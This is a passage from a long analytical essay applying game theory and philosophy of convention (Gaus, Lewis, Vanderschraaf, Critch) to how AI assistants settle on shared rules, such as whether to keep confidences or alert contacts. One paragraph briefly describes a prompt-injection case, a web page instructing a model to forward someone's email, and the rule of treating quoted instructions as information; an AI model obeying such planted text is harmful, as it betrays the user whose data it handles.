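Some researchers think developers should stop looking for one rule that suits everyone. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing ... quilt*, criticize what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the idea that rational people with enough time and information would eventually agree on a single ethics. They treat lasting disagreement as normal. In their approach, an AI system should fit the norms of the setting it works in, communities should be able to customize it,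 its norms should keep adapting, and authority over it should be spread among many bodies. They fear a single standard would provoke resistance and erode trust in institutions.

Gaus starts from much the same view of disagreement but expects people with different values to settle on shared rules. In the running example, community rules would be attractive if the communities were fairly separate. A religious congregation might want alerts to go to its minister, while people who have escaped abusive families might want a guarantee that no relative receives one, so a single rule would serve at least one of these groups badly.

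Local rules can conflict when a conversation concerns people from more than one community. If a user belongs to the privacy group and the sister to the protection group, someone has to decide whose rule applies. Leibo and colleagues recognize that a community's norms often affect outsiders, and they look to courts, legislatures, negotiation and habits of compromise to handle the conflicts. But a rule that the user's community always prevails is also a common rule, and the two groups could disagree about whether it is better than the alternatives. Local rules therefore reduce the number of questions that need a common answer, but some remain.

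Rules could also vary by the job an AI system does. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, which everyone with a stake in them should negotiate and agree on. They expect many systems with different standards, and reject the idea of one system that serves the combined preferences of humanity. A school tutor could follow R2 while an assistant for people seeking legal advice follows R1, and the two groups might even agree on both choices. Outsiders can usually see what role a system has, so they could predict its behavior better than if its rule depended on a hidden personal setting. Varying rules by role helps least with general-purpose assistants, which the same person may use as both a tutor and a confidant.

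### Letting each group have its own rule

Personalization goes further by letting each user decide. Suppose each group gets its favorite rule, but losing common expectations leaves each group worse off by c. The privacy group then gets 10 − c and the protection group gets 7 − c.

| Cost c | Privacy group | Protection group | Compared with R1 for all (10, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 7 | Protection group gains, privacy group loses nothing |
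| 1 | 9 | 6 | Protection group gains, privacy group loses |
| 2 | 8 | 5 | Protection group gains, privacy group loses |
| 3 | 7 | 4 | Protection group gains nothing, privacy group loses |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | Both lose |

If c is zero, personalization is at least as good for both groups as either common rule, so they have no reason to disagree. If c is between 0 and 3, personalization is a third acceptable option. Both groups rank it second, with the privacy group ranking R1 first and the protection group ranking R2 first. Once c reaches 3, R1 is at least as good as personalization for both groups, and above 3 both strictly prefer R1. The second elimination then removes personalization.

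The value of c also determines which game the groups are in. Suppose a developer offers the setting, so that a group can have its own rule without the other's consent. A group also loses c if it has the rule it likes less while the other group has a different rule.

| | Protection group acts on R1 | Protection group acts on R2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Privacy group acts on R1** | 10, 4 | 10 − c, 7 − c |
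| **Privacy group acts on R2** | 6 − c, 4 − c | 6, 7 |

When c is below 3, the only equilibrium is for each group to keep its own rule. The protection group can get more than 4 by abandoning a common R1, and the privacy group can get more than 6 by abandoning a common R2. When c is between 3 and 4, the only equilibrium is a common R1, the privacy group's preferred rule, because the protection group would rather accept R1 than stay apart, while the privacy group would still rather stay apart than accept R2. Both common rules are strict equilibria only when c is above 4, so the groups are playing the impure coordination game only in that range.

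These thresholds don't require comparing one group's payoffs with the other's, and the cost need not be the same for both. The protection group need only prefer sharing R1 to having R2 for itself alone, and the privacy group need only prefer sharing R2 to having R1 for itself alone.

The formula probably overstates the value of personalization to the protection group in one respect. It assumes that members get nearly all they want once R2 covers them. But they may support R2 because of what they think strangers deserve, and the strangers in most danger may have chosen R1 or never opened the settings. Let s be the share of users in danger whose assistant follows R2. If the group cares only about users in danger, and its payoff rises evenly from 4 to 7 as s goes from 0 to 1, personalization gives it 4 + 3s − c. It prefers this to a common R1 only if c is below 3s. That threshold is 3 if all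 users in danger are covered, 1.5 if half are, and 0.3 if a tenth are.

The default then matters a great deal. Trusted Contact requires a user to think ahead, pick someone and wait for them to accept, which people in a crisis are unlikely to do. If alerts were on unless a user turned them off, s would be higher, but more people would have their secrets revealed because they had never looked at the settings. Whatever settings it offers, an assistant needs a rule for users who make no choice, so the groups still have to choose between R1 and R2 for those users.

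### What surveys would need to ask

Whether the game fits real people depends on how they rank all the outcomes, so asking only for their favorite rule would not settle it. A useful survey would have people rank at least four outcomes: every assistant follows R1, every assistant follows R2, each user chooses, and nobody can be sure what an assistant will do. The game would fit if people ranked both common rules above the other two outcomes but disagreed about which rule was better. If nearly everyone ranked user choice second, personalization would be the natural compromise.

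OpenAI drew on public input from what it calls a Collective Alignment process for its September 2025 update to the Model Spec, and it also collects criticism through feedback forms. Such input can show that people favor or dislike a behavior, but it can't show that a rule is eligible unless people also compare the rule with having none. The question would need careful wording, because many respondents would imagine that an assistant with no rule stays silent, which is nearly R1.

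Since every member of Gaus's public has a veto, a large majority would not be enough either. If 5% of respondents ranked R2 below having no rule, researchers would have to find out whether those people kept their view after seeing how the alerts worked. Follow-up interviews could do this better than a single questionnaire.

### Sorting some real rules

Some rules in the October 2025 Model Spec fit this form better than others. The classifications below are judgments about what people probably want, and better evidence could change them.

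| Rule | Do people gain by having the same rule? | Do they disagree about which is best? | Closest description |
|---|---|---|---|
| No swearing unless the context calls for it | Hardly | Yes | Personal choice |
| No detailed instructions for building a bomb | Yes | Hardly | One acceptable rule |
| Treat instructions inside quoted text as information | Yes | A little | Pure coordination |
| No political persuasion tailored to a particular person | Yes, but each side is tempted to break it | A little | Prisoner's dilemma |
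| No reporting of wrongdoing on the model's own initiative | Largely | Yes | Impure coordination |

Swearing is a case where c is close to zero. OpenAI makes its rule against swearing a guideline, which context alone can override, so a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate lifts the rule without anyone else needing to know. The bomb rule is at the other extreme. OpenAI does not let users or businesses override it, and since hardly anyone would accept the opposite rule, there is no second option to coordinate on.

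The rule about quoted text protects users from hidden commands. If a web page contains an instruction to forward someone's email, the model should treat it as part of the page and not obey it. OpenAI recommends standard formats that mark off such text. Developers and websites benefit from using the same formats, and few people have strong feelings about which ones they use.

The Model Spec allows a model to write a political speech for a general audience but not a political letter that plays on a particular neighbor's insecurities. Two campaigns might both prefer a world without such letters, yet each could gain by sending them whatever the other did. A developer can enforce the restraint they both prefer by refusing to write the letters for either, but only if the campaigns can't get the same help elsewhere.

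The ban on reporting wrongdoing comes closest to Gaus's game. A firm that lets another company's agent into its files needs to know whether the agent might report what it finds. Some people think an agent that discovers fraud should alert the authorities, while others expect this to produce too many false accusations. If agents followed different rules and nobody could tell them apart, firms might keep all of them out, and people on both sides could find this worse than a common rule they disliked. The case would not fit the game if those who favor reporting preferred no common rule to a ban. It would fit less well if each agent carried a reliable label showing which rule it followed, because firms could then choose the kind they wanted and having two rules would do less harm.

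## How a large population settles on one rule or splits

The matrices so far treat the privacy group and the protection group as one player each. In a real population, each person in these groups looks at what others are doing and makes their own choice. They settle on a common rule only if enough of them choose the same one.

### An example with nine players

In *The Demands of Impartiality and the Evolution of Morality*, Gaus argued that impartial reflection can only narrow the choice of moral rules, and that people of good will must settle on one through their actual interactions. An example with nine people, A to I, shows how this can happen. Each person acts on either rule x or rule y. A values x at 10 and y at 2. Each person after A values x one point less and y one point more than the person before, so E values both at 6, and I values x at 2 and y at 10. A person's payoff is the value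 they place on the rule they act on, multiplied by the number of other people who act on it. The last two columns give the payoffs when all nine people act on the same rule, so that each person matches eight others.

| Player | Value of x | Value of y | Payoff if all act on x | Payoff if all act on y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 80 | 16 |
| B | 9 | 3 | 72 | 24 |
| C | 8 | 4 | 64 | 32 |
| D | 7 | 5 | 56 | 40 |
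| E | 6 | 6 | 48 | 48 |
| F | 5 | 7 | 40 | 56 |
| G | 4 | 8 | 32 | 64 |
| H | 3 | 9 | 24 | 72 |
| I | 2 | 10 | 16 | 80 |

At first, A to D act on x and F to I act on y. E would get 24 from either rule (6 × 4), so E flips a coin. If it lands on x, five of the nine act on x. F is now getting 21 from y (7 × 3) and would get 25 from x (5 × 5), so F switches. G is then getting 16 from y (8 × 2) and would get 24 from x (4 × 6), so G switches too. H switches next, because H is getting 9 from y and would get 21 from x. Nobody else now acts on y, so I gets nothing from it and switches to x, which gives 16.

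The game has increasing returns: people get more from a rule as more people act on it. Each person who switches from y to x makes x more attractive and y less so, so a lead of one person can grow until it includes everybody. But the lead grows only if someone on y would gain by switching at the current numbers. Straight after the coin flip, F, who barely preferred y, was the only one of the four people on y with a reason to switch. G, for example, was getting 24 from y and would have got only 20 from x.

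The nine payoffs add up to 432 whichever rule wins, assuming that a point is worth the same to everyone. E gets 48 either way. A gets 80 if the coin lands on x and 16 if it lands on y, and I gets the opposite, so chance changes only who gains. The totals are equal because the table is symmetrical. If it weren't, the coin could pick the rule with the lower total.

Some people lose from the convergence itself. H's payoff falls from 27 just after the flip to 24 when everyone acts on x, and I's falls from 30 to 16. Both had good reason to switch once the others had, but they would have preferred F and G not to switch.

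A population may never converge if it is evenly divided between groups with opposed rankings. Suppose the table is changed so that A to D all value x at 10 and y at 2, F to I all value x at 2 and y at 10, and E joins x as before. Each of the four people on y now gets 30 from it (10 × 3) and would get 10 from x (2 × 5), so nobody moves. In the original table, a small lead could win over people who were nearly indifferent between the rules, but in the new table E is the only such person.

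This may partly explain a result that surprised Gaus. In *Self-organizing moral systems* (2018), he explored computer models of people with diverse views of justice and found that more diversity can sometimes make agreement more likely. Nine people with nine different rankings converge here, but two solid blocs and one neutral person do not.

### When a split lasts

The same kind of comparison gives an exact condition for a split in a large population. Assume that people are paired at random and that each person must act on a single rule with everyone they meet. In the running example, a pair might be a user and a friend who could receive an alert. If both act on the same rule, each gets their group's payoff for that rule. Otherwise, both get 0.

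Take a group that values its own rule at a and the other group's rule at b, and let s be its share of the population. In a split, a member who keeps to the group's rule finds a match in a share s of meetings and expects a × s. A member who switches alone matches the other group instead and expects b × (1 − s). Keeping the rule is better if

a × s > b × (1 − s), which means s > b/(a + b).

The privacy group values R1 at 10 and R2 at 6, so it keeps R1 as long as it makes up more than 6/16, or 37.5%, of the population. The protection group values R2 at 7 and R1 at 4, so it keeps R2 as long as it makes up more than 4/11, or about 36%. The split therefore lasts while the privacy group is between 37.5% and about 64% of the population. These limits, 3/8 and 7/11, are the same as in the two-player game, where they were probabilities that the other side would act on R1.

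| Privacy group's share | What happens | Payoffs in a split | Common rules that both groups would prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Privacy group moves to R2 | – | – |
| 40% | Split lasts | 4, 4.2 | R2 |
| 50% | Split lasts | 5, 3.5 | R1 and R2 |
| 62% | Split lasts | 6.2, 2.7 | R1 |
| 70% | Protection group moves to R1 | – | – |

When the population is split evenly between the two rules, the privacy group gets 5 and the protection group gets 3.5. Both would do better under either common rule, since R1 would give them 10 and 4 respectively, and R2 would give them 6 and 7. But even if everyone can see that the split is wasteful, no one has a reason to switch first, because a member of the privacy group who switched alone would drop to 3 and a member of the protection group would drop to 2.

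Each group values its own rule more than the other's, so b/(a + b) is always less than one half. Two equal groups can therefore stay split under random meetings, however mild their preferences, but mild preferences make the split easier to upset. If a group values its own rule at 10 and the other at 9, its threshold is 9/19, and it gives way once its share falls below about 47%.

A split can be stable even when both groups would be better off under one common rule. To rule this out, each group must get more from the split than from everyone following the other group's rule, so a × s must be greater than b for each group. In the running example, the privacy group would need a share above 60% and the protection group would need one above 4/7, or about 57%. These shares add up to more than 100%, so every stable split in the example is worse for both groups than at least one common rule.

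### Neary's competing conventions

*Competing conventions* (Neary 2012) analyzes a game of this kind, called the Language Game, in a finite population. Each person belongs to one of two groups and must choose one action to use with everyone else. Everyone choosing the same action is a strict equilibrium, whichever action it is. The split is also an equilibrium if the smaller group's preferences are strong enough. This agrees with the condition derived above. The larger group has more than half of the population, so it always passes its own threshold, and only the smaller group can have a reason to switch.

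Neary found that growing relative to the other group or adapting faster never hurts a group in the long run, but having stronger preferences can. If the protection group is 30% of the population, it adopts R1 and gets a payoff of 4. If it valued R2 at 10 instead of 7, its threshold would fall to 4/14, or about 29%, so it would keep R2 and get 3. The privacy group would get 7 instead of 10.

In *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*, Lim and Neary (2016) tested the game on students in Hong Kong. Groups of 20 played it for 200 rounds without talking to one another. After each round, they learned how many people had chosen each action, but not which group they belonged to. The three versions of the game divided the population 11–9, 12–8 and 15–5. In all three, the smaller group had the stronger preferences and the split outcome was an equilibrium.

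All four sessions of the 11–9 version began very close to the split, but none stayed there. The populations eventually converged on one action, which was the smaller group's favorite in the 11–9 version and the larger group's in the other two. More than 92% of choices were the best reply to the previous round, so the players mostly behaved as the theory assumes. The exceptions were often deliberate. People who had just gone against their best reply did so again about half the time, and some said afterwards that they had wanted to show they were unhappy with how things stood.

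The experiment is weaker evidence about large populations, because with only 20 players, very few need to switch to end a split. In the 15–5 version, if one of the five switched, the other four would do better to follow. In the other versions, two players switching could have the same effect. The thresholds are shares of the population, so among 20 million people, a million or more would have to switch at about the same time.

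Both groups would have been better off than in the split if everyone had used the larger group's favorite. Lim and Neary make an exception of the 15–5 version, saying that the split there is not worse for both groups than a common action. But by their own payoffs it is worse for both, since the larger group gets 0.43 and the smaller group 0.17 in the split, compared with 0.58 and 0.20 if everyone uses the larger group's favorite.

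### When people mostly meet their own group

People tend to spend more time with others who share their values than they would if they met at random, and this makes a split more durable and less wasteful. Let m be the share of a group's dealings that are with its own members. The group keeps its rule if m is above b/(a + b), and its size matters only through its effect on m. A privacy group with only 5% of the population could keep R1 indefinitely if two fifths of its members' dealings were with one another.

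If two equal-sized groups each have 90% of their dealings among themselves, the split gives (9, 6.3). The privacy group now prefers the split to R2, and the protection group prefers it to R1, so neither common rule is better for both. With equal groups, this holds whenever m is above 60%. Below that, both would be better off with R2.

Research on networks supports the idea that clusters of people can preserve a convention, but not always. In simulations from *Evolution of Coordination in Social Networks* (2010), which included a real network of co-authors, tight communities kept a convention with lower payoffs while the rest of the network used a better one. But when people occasionally changed their behavior at random, a convention with even a tiny advantage could spread from a minority to the whole network.

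In those simulations, everyone had the same reason to prefer the better convention. Neither R1 nor R2 is better for everyone, because each group gets more from its own favorite. Neary and Newton (2017) studied this kind of disagreement in *Heterogeneity in preferences and behavior in threshold models*. They identified a class of networks in which, if the network is large enough, people with different favorites will nearly always end up behaving differently, however weak their preferences are. Pęski (2021) notes that completely uniform behavior is very rare in reality, even when people gain from matching, and that differences in taste are an obvious reason.

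How far this applies to the running example depends on whose expectations matter. Under R2, the person who gets the alert is likely to be a relative or close friend. If family members tend to share values, m could be high, and the two rules could coexist fairly easily. But parents and teenagers may well disagree about privacy, and they can't sort themselves into separate households because of it.

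The calculations also assume that each person must use one rule with everyone they meet. Two equal groups that meet at random could do better if people knew which group the other person belonged to. The privacy group could use R1 among its own members and R2 with outsiders, while the protection group used R2 throughout. The payoffs would be (8, 7), compared with (6, 7) if everyone used R2. If the protection group adapted instead, they would be (10, 5.5), compared with (10, 4) if everyone used R1. An assistant could follow such a pattern if it knew which rule each pair of people expected. The groups would still disagree about which of them should adapt, and the arrangement would require people to reveal something about their values.

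### When one developer moves many users

A split lasts because each person would have to switch rules alone. A developer can remove that obstacle by changing the rule for all its users at once.

In the earlier example, two equal groups meet at random and are split between R1 and R2. Suppose one developer serves 30% of the population, drawn evenly from both groups, and its users currently choose their own rule. If the developer puts all of them on R2 and they adapt, the share of people acting on R1 falls from 50% to 35%, which is below the privacy group's threshold of 37.5%. The remaining members of the privacy group then expect 3.5 from R1 and 3.9 from R2, so they switch to R2 too. If the developer put all its users on R1 instead, R1's share would rise to 65% and the rest of the protection group would switch to R1. A developer needs more than 25% of the population to move everyone to R2,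 and a little over 27% to move everyone to R1. Both groups would gain from either move, but each would prefer the move to its own favorite rule.

A common rule is harder to dislodge, though a large enough developer could still do it. *Beyond Dominance and Nash* measures the resilience of an equilibrium by how many people can defect without giving anyone else a reason to join them. If everyone acts on R1, about 36% of the population can defect, because the protection group starts to gain from switching to R2 once more than 4/11 of people act on it. That many people are unlikely to defect independently at the same time, but a developer with 40% of the population could move them all with one update. The rest of the protection group, another 30% of the population, would then join them, and with 70% of people on R2, the privacy group would switch too.

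In the nine-player example, the person who decided the outcome was indifferent between the rules and flipped a coin. A developer in this position makes a choice, possibly for commercial reasons, and the group that gets its second-best rule can reasonably demand an explanation.

Users can also resist. When the developer that serves 30% of the population imposes R2, it moves members of the privacy group who make up 15% of the population to that rule. None of them would gain by switching individually to a rival that offers R1. But if a third of them switched together, R1's share would go back up to 40%, and the split would survive.

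## Lewis's account of convention

Whether people act on R1 or R2 depends on what they expect others to do, and the calculations so far have taken those expectations as given. The philosopher David Lewis explained how they arise in his book *Convention* (1969). He started from the puzzle that words seem to have their meanings by convention, but people couldn't have agreed on the first meanings without already having a language. Lewis answered that a convention doesn't need an agreement, because people can keep up a practice just because each expects the others to.

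### The definition

Lewis defined a convention as a regularity in how the members of a population behave in a situation that keeps recurring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his full definition, which has five conditions:

1. Everyone conforms to the regularity.
2. Everyone expects everyone else to conform.
3. Everyone has approximately the same preferences about all possible combinations of actions.
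4. Everyone prefers that everyone conform, provided that at least all but one do.
5. Some incompatible regularity would have served instead: everyone would prefer that everyone conform to it, provided that at least all but one did.

All of this must also be common knowledge, which means roughly that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. As Coleman explains in *Lewis's Notion of a Convention*, Lewis later replaced "everyone" with "almost everyone", so a convention can have a few exceptions.

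Because a convention must have an alternative, it is arbitrary, but only in the sense that another option could have served instead. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) gives the example of greetings. Some groups shake hands and others bow or kiss on the cheek, and any of these would work if everyone did it. If R1 became the common rule, it would be arbitrary in this sense because R2 could also have served, even though neither group is indifferent between them.

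An AI assistant that follows R1 is not a party to the convention. In a 1976 reply to his critic Dale Jamieson, Lewis imagined someone who wants addresses spaced in the usual way but leaves the job to programmed machines. He held that the person belongs to the population with the convention and the machines do not, so the convention is to see to it that addresses have the usual spacing. By the same reasoning, a convention among developers would be to see to it that their assistants keep confidences, and a convention among users would be to rely on this.

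Lewis's reply also helps to describe a split. Some philosophers follow one system for quotation marks and some follow another. Lewis thought people could reasonably say either that there was no convention or that there were two. He suggested speaking of conventions *within* a population when only parts of it participate. If the privacy group keeps to R1 and the protection group to R2, there may be two conventions within the public but none for the public as a whole.

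### Caring what others do

In a Nash equilibrium, no one would do better by changing only their own choice. Lewis required something stricter, a coordination equilibrium, in which no one would be better off if any one person, themselves or someone else, had acted differently.

Both R1 and R2 pass this test. If either group switches alone, both get 0, so each group wants to stay and wants the other to stay too. The protection group can wish that everyone followed R2 and still not want anyone to abandon R1 alone.

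The lobbying contest described earlier as a game of chicken fails the test. When one group holds firm and the other gives way, the first gets 4 and the second gets 2. The second group can't gain by changing its own choice, but it would get 3 if the first also gave way, so it has no interest in the first continuing to hold firm.

### How far rankings may diverge

Lewis also required that "coincidence of interest predominates", meaning that the differences between the players' payoffs in any one cell of the matrix must be small compared with some of the differences between cells. He allowed the payoffs to be rescaled before this comparison because the zero point and unit of each player's payoffs are arbitrary.

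In one of Lewis's own examples, two people want to meet at one of three places, and each has a different favorite. Payoffs differ by at most 0.5 within a cell and by at most 1.5 between cells, which Lewis considered acceptable. For R1 and R2, the most favorable rescaling multiplies the protection group's payoffs by 6/7 and then adds 23/7.

| Outcome | Privacy group | Protection group, rescaled | Difference |
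|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone follows R1 | 10 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| Everyone follows R2 | 6 | 9.3 | 3.3 |
| Mismatch | 0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

The largest difference between cells is 10, so the ratio is about one third, as it is in Lewis's example.

The same calculation works for any payoffs. Let a be the privacy group's payoff from R2 as a fraction of its payoff from R1, and let b be the protection group's payoff from R1 as a fraction of its payoff from R2. If a mismatch gives both groups 0, the lowest ratio that rescaling can achieve is

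(1 − ab)/2.

If each group values the other's favorite rule at 90% of its own, the ratio is just under 0.1. At 50%, it is 0.375. It reaches one half when either group is indifferent between the other's favorite and having no rule, and at that point the other's favorite is no longer eligible. Lewis gave no cutoff for "small", so his test doesn't set any lesser degree of disagreement that would make a convention impossible.

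The third condition in his definition sounds stricter. The two groups don't have "approximately the same preferences" in any ordinary sense, since they rank the two best outcomes in opposite orders. Coleman takes Lewis to mean that the game must be very close to pure coordination. In his example of what could otherwise go wrong, one player leads the other to expect one action and then profits by taking another. But that can't happen with R1 and R2, because a group that tricked the other into a mismatch would get 0.

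Lewis's other remarks support a more generous reading. He allowed that someone might prefer the language of their ancestors to that of their conquerors and still take part in a convention of speaking the conquerors' language. He wrote that the alternatives need not be equally good, as long as each person would go along with any of them once the rest did. His 1975 revision has no separate condition about similar preferences. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it for language, people need only prefer general conformity to slightly-less-than-general conformity.

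Critics have objected that Lewis's theory is a poor guide to morality because it leaves out conflicts of interest, which most moral rules deal with. In *Conventions and Moral Norms*, Verbeek (2008) replies that conventions can also arise when interests conflict. The choice between R1 and R2 involves less conflict than many such cases because both groups want a common rule, and on the generous reading it fits Lewis's account.

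### Precedent and salience

A population with two possible conventions still needs a way to settle on one. Explicit agreement works well when people can talk, because each person learns what the others intend. Without agreement, people can look for an option that stands out, which Lewis called salient. It need not be the best option and could even be conspicuously bad, as long as people notice it and expect others to notice it too.

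Precedent is one source of salience. In Lewis's hometown of Oberlin, Ohio, the telephone system used to cut off local calls after three minutes. Residents developed the habit that the original caller would ring back, and newcomers learned to do the same. Having the person called ring back would have worked nearly as well, but once people had seen one solution succeed, they expected others to use it again.

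Precedents can conflict, because a new situation resembles old ones in several ways. Suppose you rang me yesterday, the line dropped, and you rang back. If I ring you today and the line drops again, the precedent might mean that you should ring back again or that I should, as the original caller. An AI assistant that learns of a danger raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. People who compare the assistant to a diary will expect R1, and those who compare it to a teacher who notices that a pupil is in trouble will expect R2.

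Salience may therefore favor one side's preferred rule without anyone having argued for it, leaving the other side with its second choice. R1 may stand out because "tell no one" is shorter and easier to guess than a rule that has to specify whom to alert and when. A developer could also make R2 stand out by advertising it heavily.

The group that likes the salient rule less must also be willing to follow it. Lewis measured how hard an equilibrium is to reach by how confident people must be that others will do their part. By the thresholds worked out earlier, each group will follow the rule it likes less only if it is more than 60% sure that the other group will follow that rule too. A slight tendency to notice one rule first would not be enough unless each group also expected the other to be swayed by it.

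### Rules that users do not know about

An assistant could follow R1 in every conversation without R1 being a convention. If neither group knew about the rule, neither could plan around it, as with the undisclosed thresholds for calling the police.

Telling each user privately would help, but it would leave people unsure what others know. Suppose a user knows that the assistant follows R2, but his sister has never heard of alerts and may mistake one for a scam. If he doubts that she would act on an alert, he has less reason to rely on alerts himself.

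Lewis gave the "first full-fledged philosophical analysis" of common knowledge, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge*. Coleman sets out three conditions for a state of affairs to make something common knowledge. Everyone must have reason to believe that the state of affairs holds, it must indicate to everyone that everyone has reason to believe this, and it must indicate the fact in question. A notice at the start of every chat could meet these conditions among users, because anyone who saw it would realize that other users saw it too. A clause in a long policy document probably couldn't, because people who read it have little reason to think that others did. The sister isn't part of the chat, so she would have to learn of the rule another way.

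The full definition may be too strict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Ken Binmore and Richard Moore among those who reject the common knowledge condition, and *Common Knowledge and Convention* notes that evolutionary analyses show it is unnecessary in certain classes of games. Coleman objects that experienced drivers keep to the right out of habit, without thinking about what others expect. Jamieson made a similar point about eating soup with a spoon. Lewis replied that people do this from habit, but that the habit lasts because of expectations and preferences that would surface if anything changed. Users likewise need not think about R1 whenever they confide in an assistant, but they need some grounds for relying on it, and those who deal with them need to know what to expect.

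### Prevalence and quality

A convention can be worse for everyone than an available alternative. Under Lewis's first definition, players in a stag hunt who always catch rabbits separately are following a convention, though they would all eat better if they hunted stag together.

Both groups like the delayed alert less than R2, but it could become a convention in the same way and last for years while each person waited for the others to change. Surveys could show that nearly everyone follows a rule, or even that nearly everyone wants others to keep following it, without showing that another rule was better.

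Lewis thought that conventions tend to acquire moral force. On his account, a person who conforms does what suits both their own preferences and other people's, and people ought to do that, other things being equal. Those who break a convention can therefore expect reproach. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert replies that this shows only a tendency, since rational people could follow a convention without treating it as a norm. Lewis's argument also applies only once a convention exists. It gives the protection group a reason to respect R1 once everyone relies on it, but it would have given the privacy group the same kind of reason to respect R2 if everyone had relied on that rule instead.

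### When the losing side welcomes a dissenter

Suppose R1 has become the common rule, and a new AI service that follows R2 attracts 2% of the population. People meet at random, so a member of the protection group who acts on R1 now matches 98% of the people they meet, and their expected payoff falls from 4 to 3.92. Switching to R2 would give them only 0.14 (7 × 0.02), so they stay with R1. But they may be glad that the service exists, because it gets help to a few people in danger. If they value this at more than the 0.08 they lose, they are better off with the service than without it.

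R1 is still a Nash equilibrium, since no one gains by abandoning it alone. But it is no longer a coordination equilibrium, because members of the protection group want someone else to depart from it. If they are a sizable part of the population, Lewis's fourth condition fails even in its weaker version, which requires only that almost everyone prefer conformity.

Lewis considered a similar case about clothes. Most guests at a party want to dress like the majority, but some of them also want a few others to dress differently so they have someone to sneer at. Nobody regrets their own clothes, yet Lewis denied that the way the guests dress is a convention, because some of them hope that others will dress differently. He admitted that readers might find this odd.

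Members of the protection group might welcome the service only because they hope that R2 will eventually replace R1 everywhere. Lewis's definition allows this preference for a different common rule. A conditional preference, in his sense, compares two situations that differ only in one person's conduct. The test is therefore whether members would want this service to keep to R1 if every other service did so permanently. Members who would not want this no longer want general conformity.

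The failure of Lewis's condition doesn't make R1 unstable. Skyrms (2023), in *Quasi-Conventions*, points out that this condition isn't needed to explain why conventions last, and Peter Vanderschraaf leaves it out of his own theory. Gaus's argument also holds, since each member of the protection group still has reason to act on R1. But the protection group no longer has an interest in making the new service comply, and Lewis's argument that dissenters frustrate other people's preferences doesn't apply to its members, so enforcing R1 is left to the privacy group.

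### Schelling goodness

Lewis took the idea of salience from Thomas Schelling, and salient options are often called Schelling points. The AI researcher Andrew Critch (2026), in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, applies the idea to moral verdicts. He considers a hypothetical survey that asks every member of a population, separately, whether some behavior is good or bad. Each tries to give the most common answer, knowing that the others are trying to do the same. If "bad" would be the most common answer, the behavior is Schelling-bad for that population.

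Critch is most interested in a population that includes every plausible kind of civilization. Its members share no history, so they must rely on very general considerations. A civilization needs some stable expectations about who controls which resources, and stealing disrupts them. It is much easier to argue that a norm against stealing helps civilizations survive than to argue the opposite. Critch reasons that participants would notice this, expect others to notice it, and converge on judging stealing "bad". They could converge on that verdict even if some civilizations steal, or don't disapprove of stealing. In some communities Critch has known, everyone could tell that the expected verdict on premarital sex was "bad", though most people were having it.

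This game is pure coordination by design, because the participants only want to match and no one gets a higher payoff from one verdict than from the other. The privacy group and the protection group could therefore agree on which answer most people would give while disagreeing about which rule they want to live under.

The method also works best on simple questions. Critch's verdicts apply other things being equal, and Critch doesn't expect easy agreement on exceptions. A diverse population might well converge on the view that keeping confidences is good and that helping people in danger is good. The first verdict favors R1 and the second favors R2, but neither settles what to do when they conflict. One reader of Critch's essay argued that dividing a question differently can change the natural answer. That could happen here, because "Is it bad to betray a confidence?" and "Is it bad to leave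 someone in danger?" could describe the same decision by an assistant.

Asking people to choose directly between R1 and R2 would give an answer unless there was an exact tie, because 50.1% is enough under Critch's definition. If both groups learned that most people expected R1, the protection group might become confident enough to act on it. But that group would have learned what others expect without learning that R1 is better. A narrow majority would also have decided the matter, whereas Gaus gave every member of the public a veto.

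The choice of population matters too. Critch gives the example of two people who must meet in Paris without having arranged a place, and expects most people to choose the Eiffel Tower. A Parisian reader replied that the square in front of Notre-Dame had come to mind first. Privacy advocates and crisis workers could likewise have different focal points, so someone would have to decide whose expectations counted.

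Critch's framework more clearly supports having some dependable rule. One verdict Critch proposes is that it is good to uphold stable commitments about access that all sides can understand. For the assistant, this would count against quietly replacing R1 with R2, or R2 with R1, after users had come to rely on the existing rule. It would therefore help whichever group had already got its rule adopted.

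## Vanderschraaf's account: conventions that follow a public signal

Lewis required that people who follow a convention want everyone else to follow it too. The philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf thinks this requirement makes Lewis's theory too narrow. It covers conventions of coordination, in which people's interests coincide, but not what he calls conventions of partial conflict, in which some people could do better only if others made a sacrifice.

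Respect for property is an old example, which goes back to David Hume. Suppose an owner and an intruder want the same piece of land, and each can fight or back down. Herrmann and Skyrms (2025) use these payoffs for such contests in *Invention and Evolution of Correlated Conventions*:

| | Intruder backs down | Intruder fights |
|---|---|---|
| **Owner backs down** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **Owner fights** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

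This is a game of chicken, like the lobbying contest described earlier. If owners always fight and intruders always back down, an owner who backed down alone would go from 3 to 2, and an intruder who fought alone would go from 1 to 0, so the pattern is a strict Nash equilibrium. But the intruder would get 2 if the owner also backed down, and so does not want owners to follow the pattern. Lewis's definition therefore excludes it, while Vanderschraaf's includes it because he requires only that anyone who deviates alone ends up worse off.

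R1 and R2 already meet Lewis's equilibrium condition, so they don't need Vanderschraaf's looser one. The looser condition matters for R1 only in special cases, such as when the new service follows R2 and the protection group is glad that it does. R1 then fails Lewis's condition but is still a convention on Vanderschraaf's account.

### What Lewis's condition was for

The economist Robert Sugden distinguishes Lewis's condition from mutual advantage, where everyone prefers general conformity to having no rule. The property convention is mutually advantageous if people would otherwise fight all the time, since 3 and 1 are both better than 0. Gaus's first elimination is also a test of mutual advantage.

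In *Strategic Justice*, Vanderschraaf (2018) extends his account of convention to justice and keeps a requirement of mutual advantage. According to Sugden, Vanderschraaf measures advantage against a free-for-all in which people try to gain at one another's expense without any restraint, even prudence. More rules meet the requirement when the baseline is that harsh. The privacy group would rather have an unpredictable assistant than the police rule, but it might accept the police rule if the alternative were an assistant that anyone could turn against its users. The unpredictable assistant seems the fairer baseline for AI rules because it is closer to what people would actually face.

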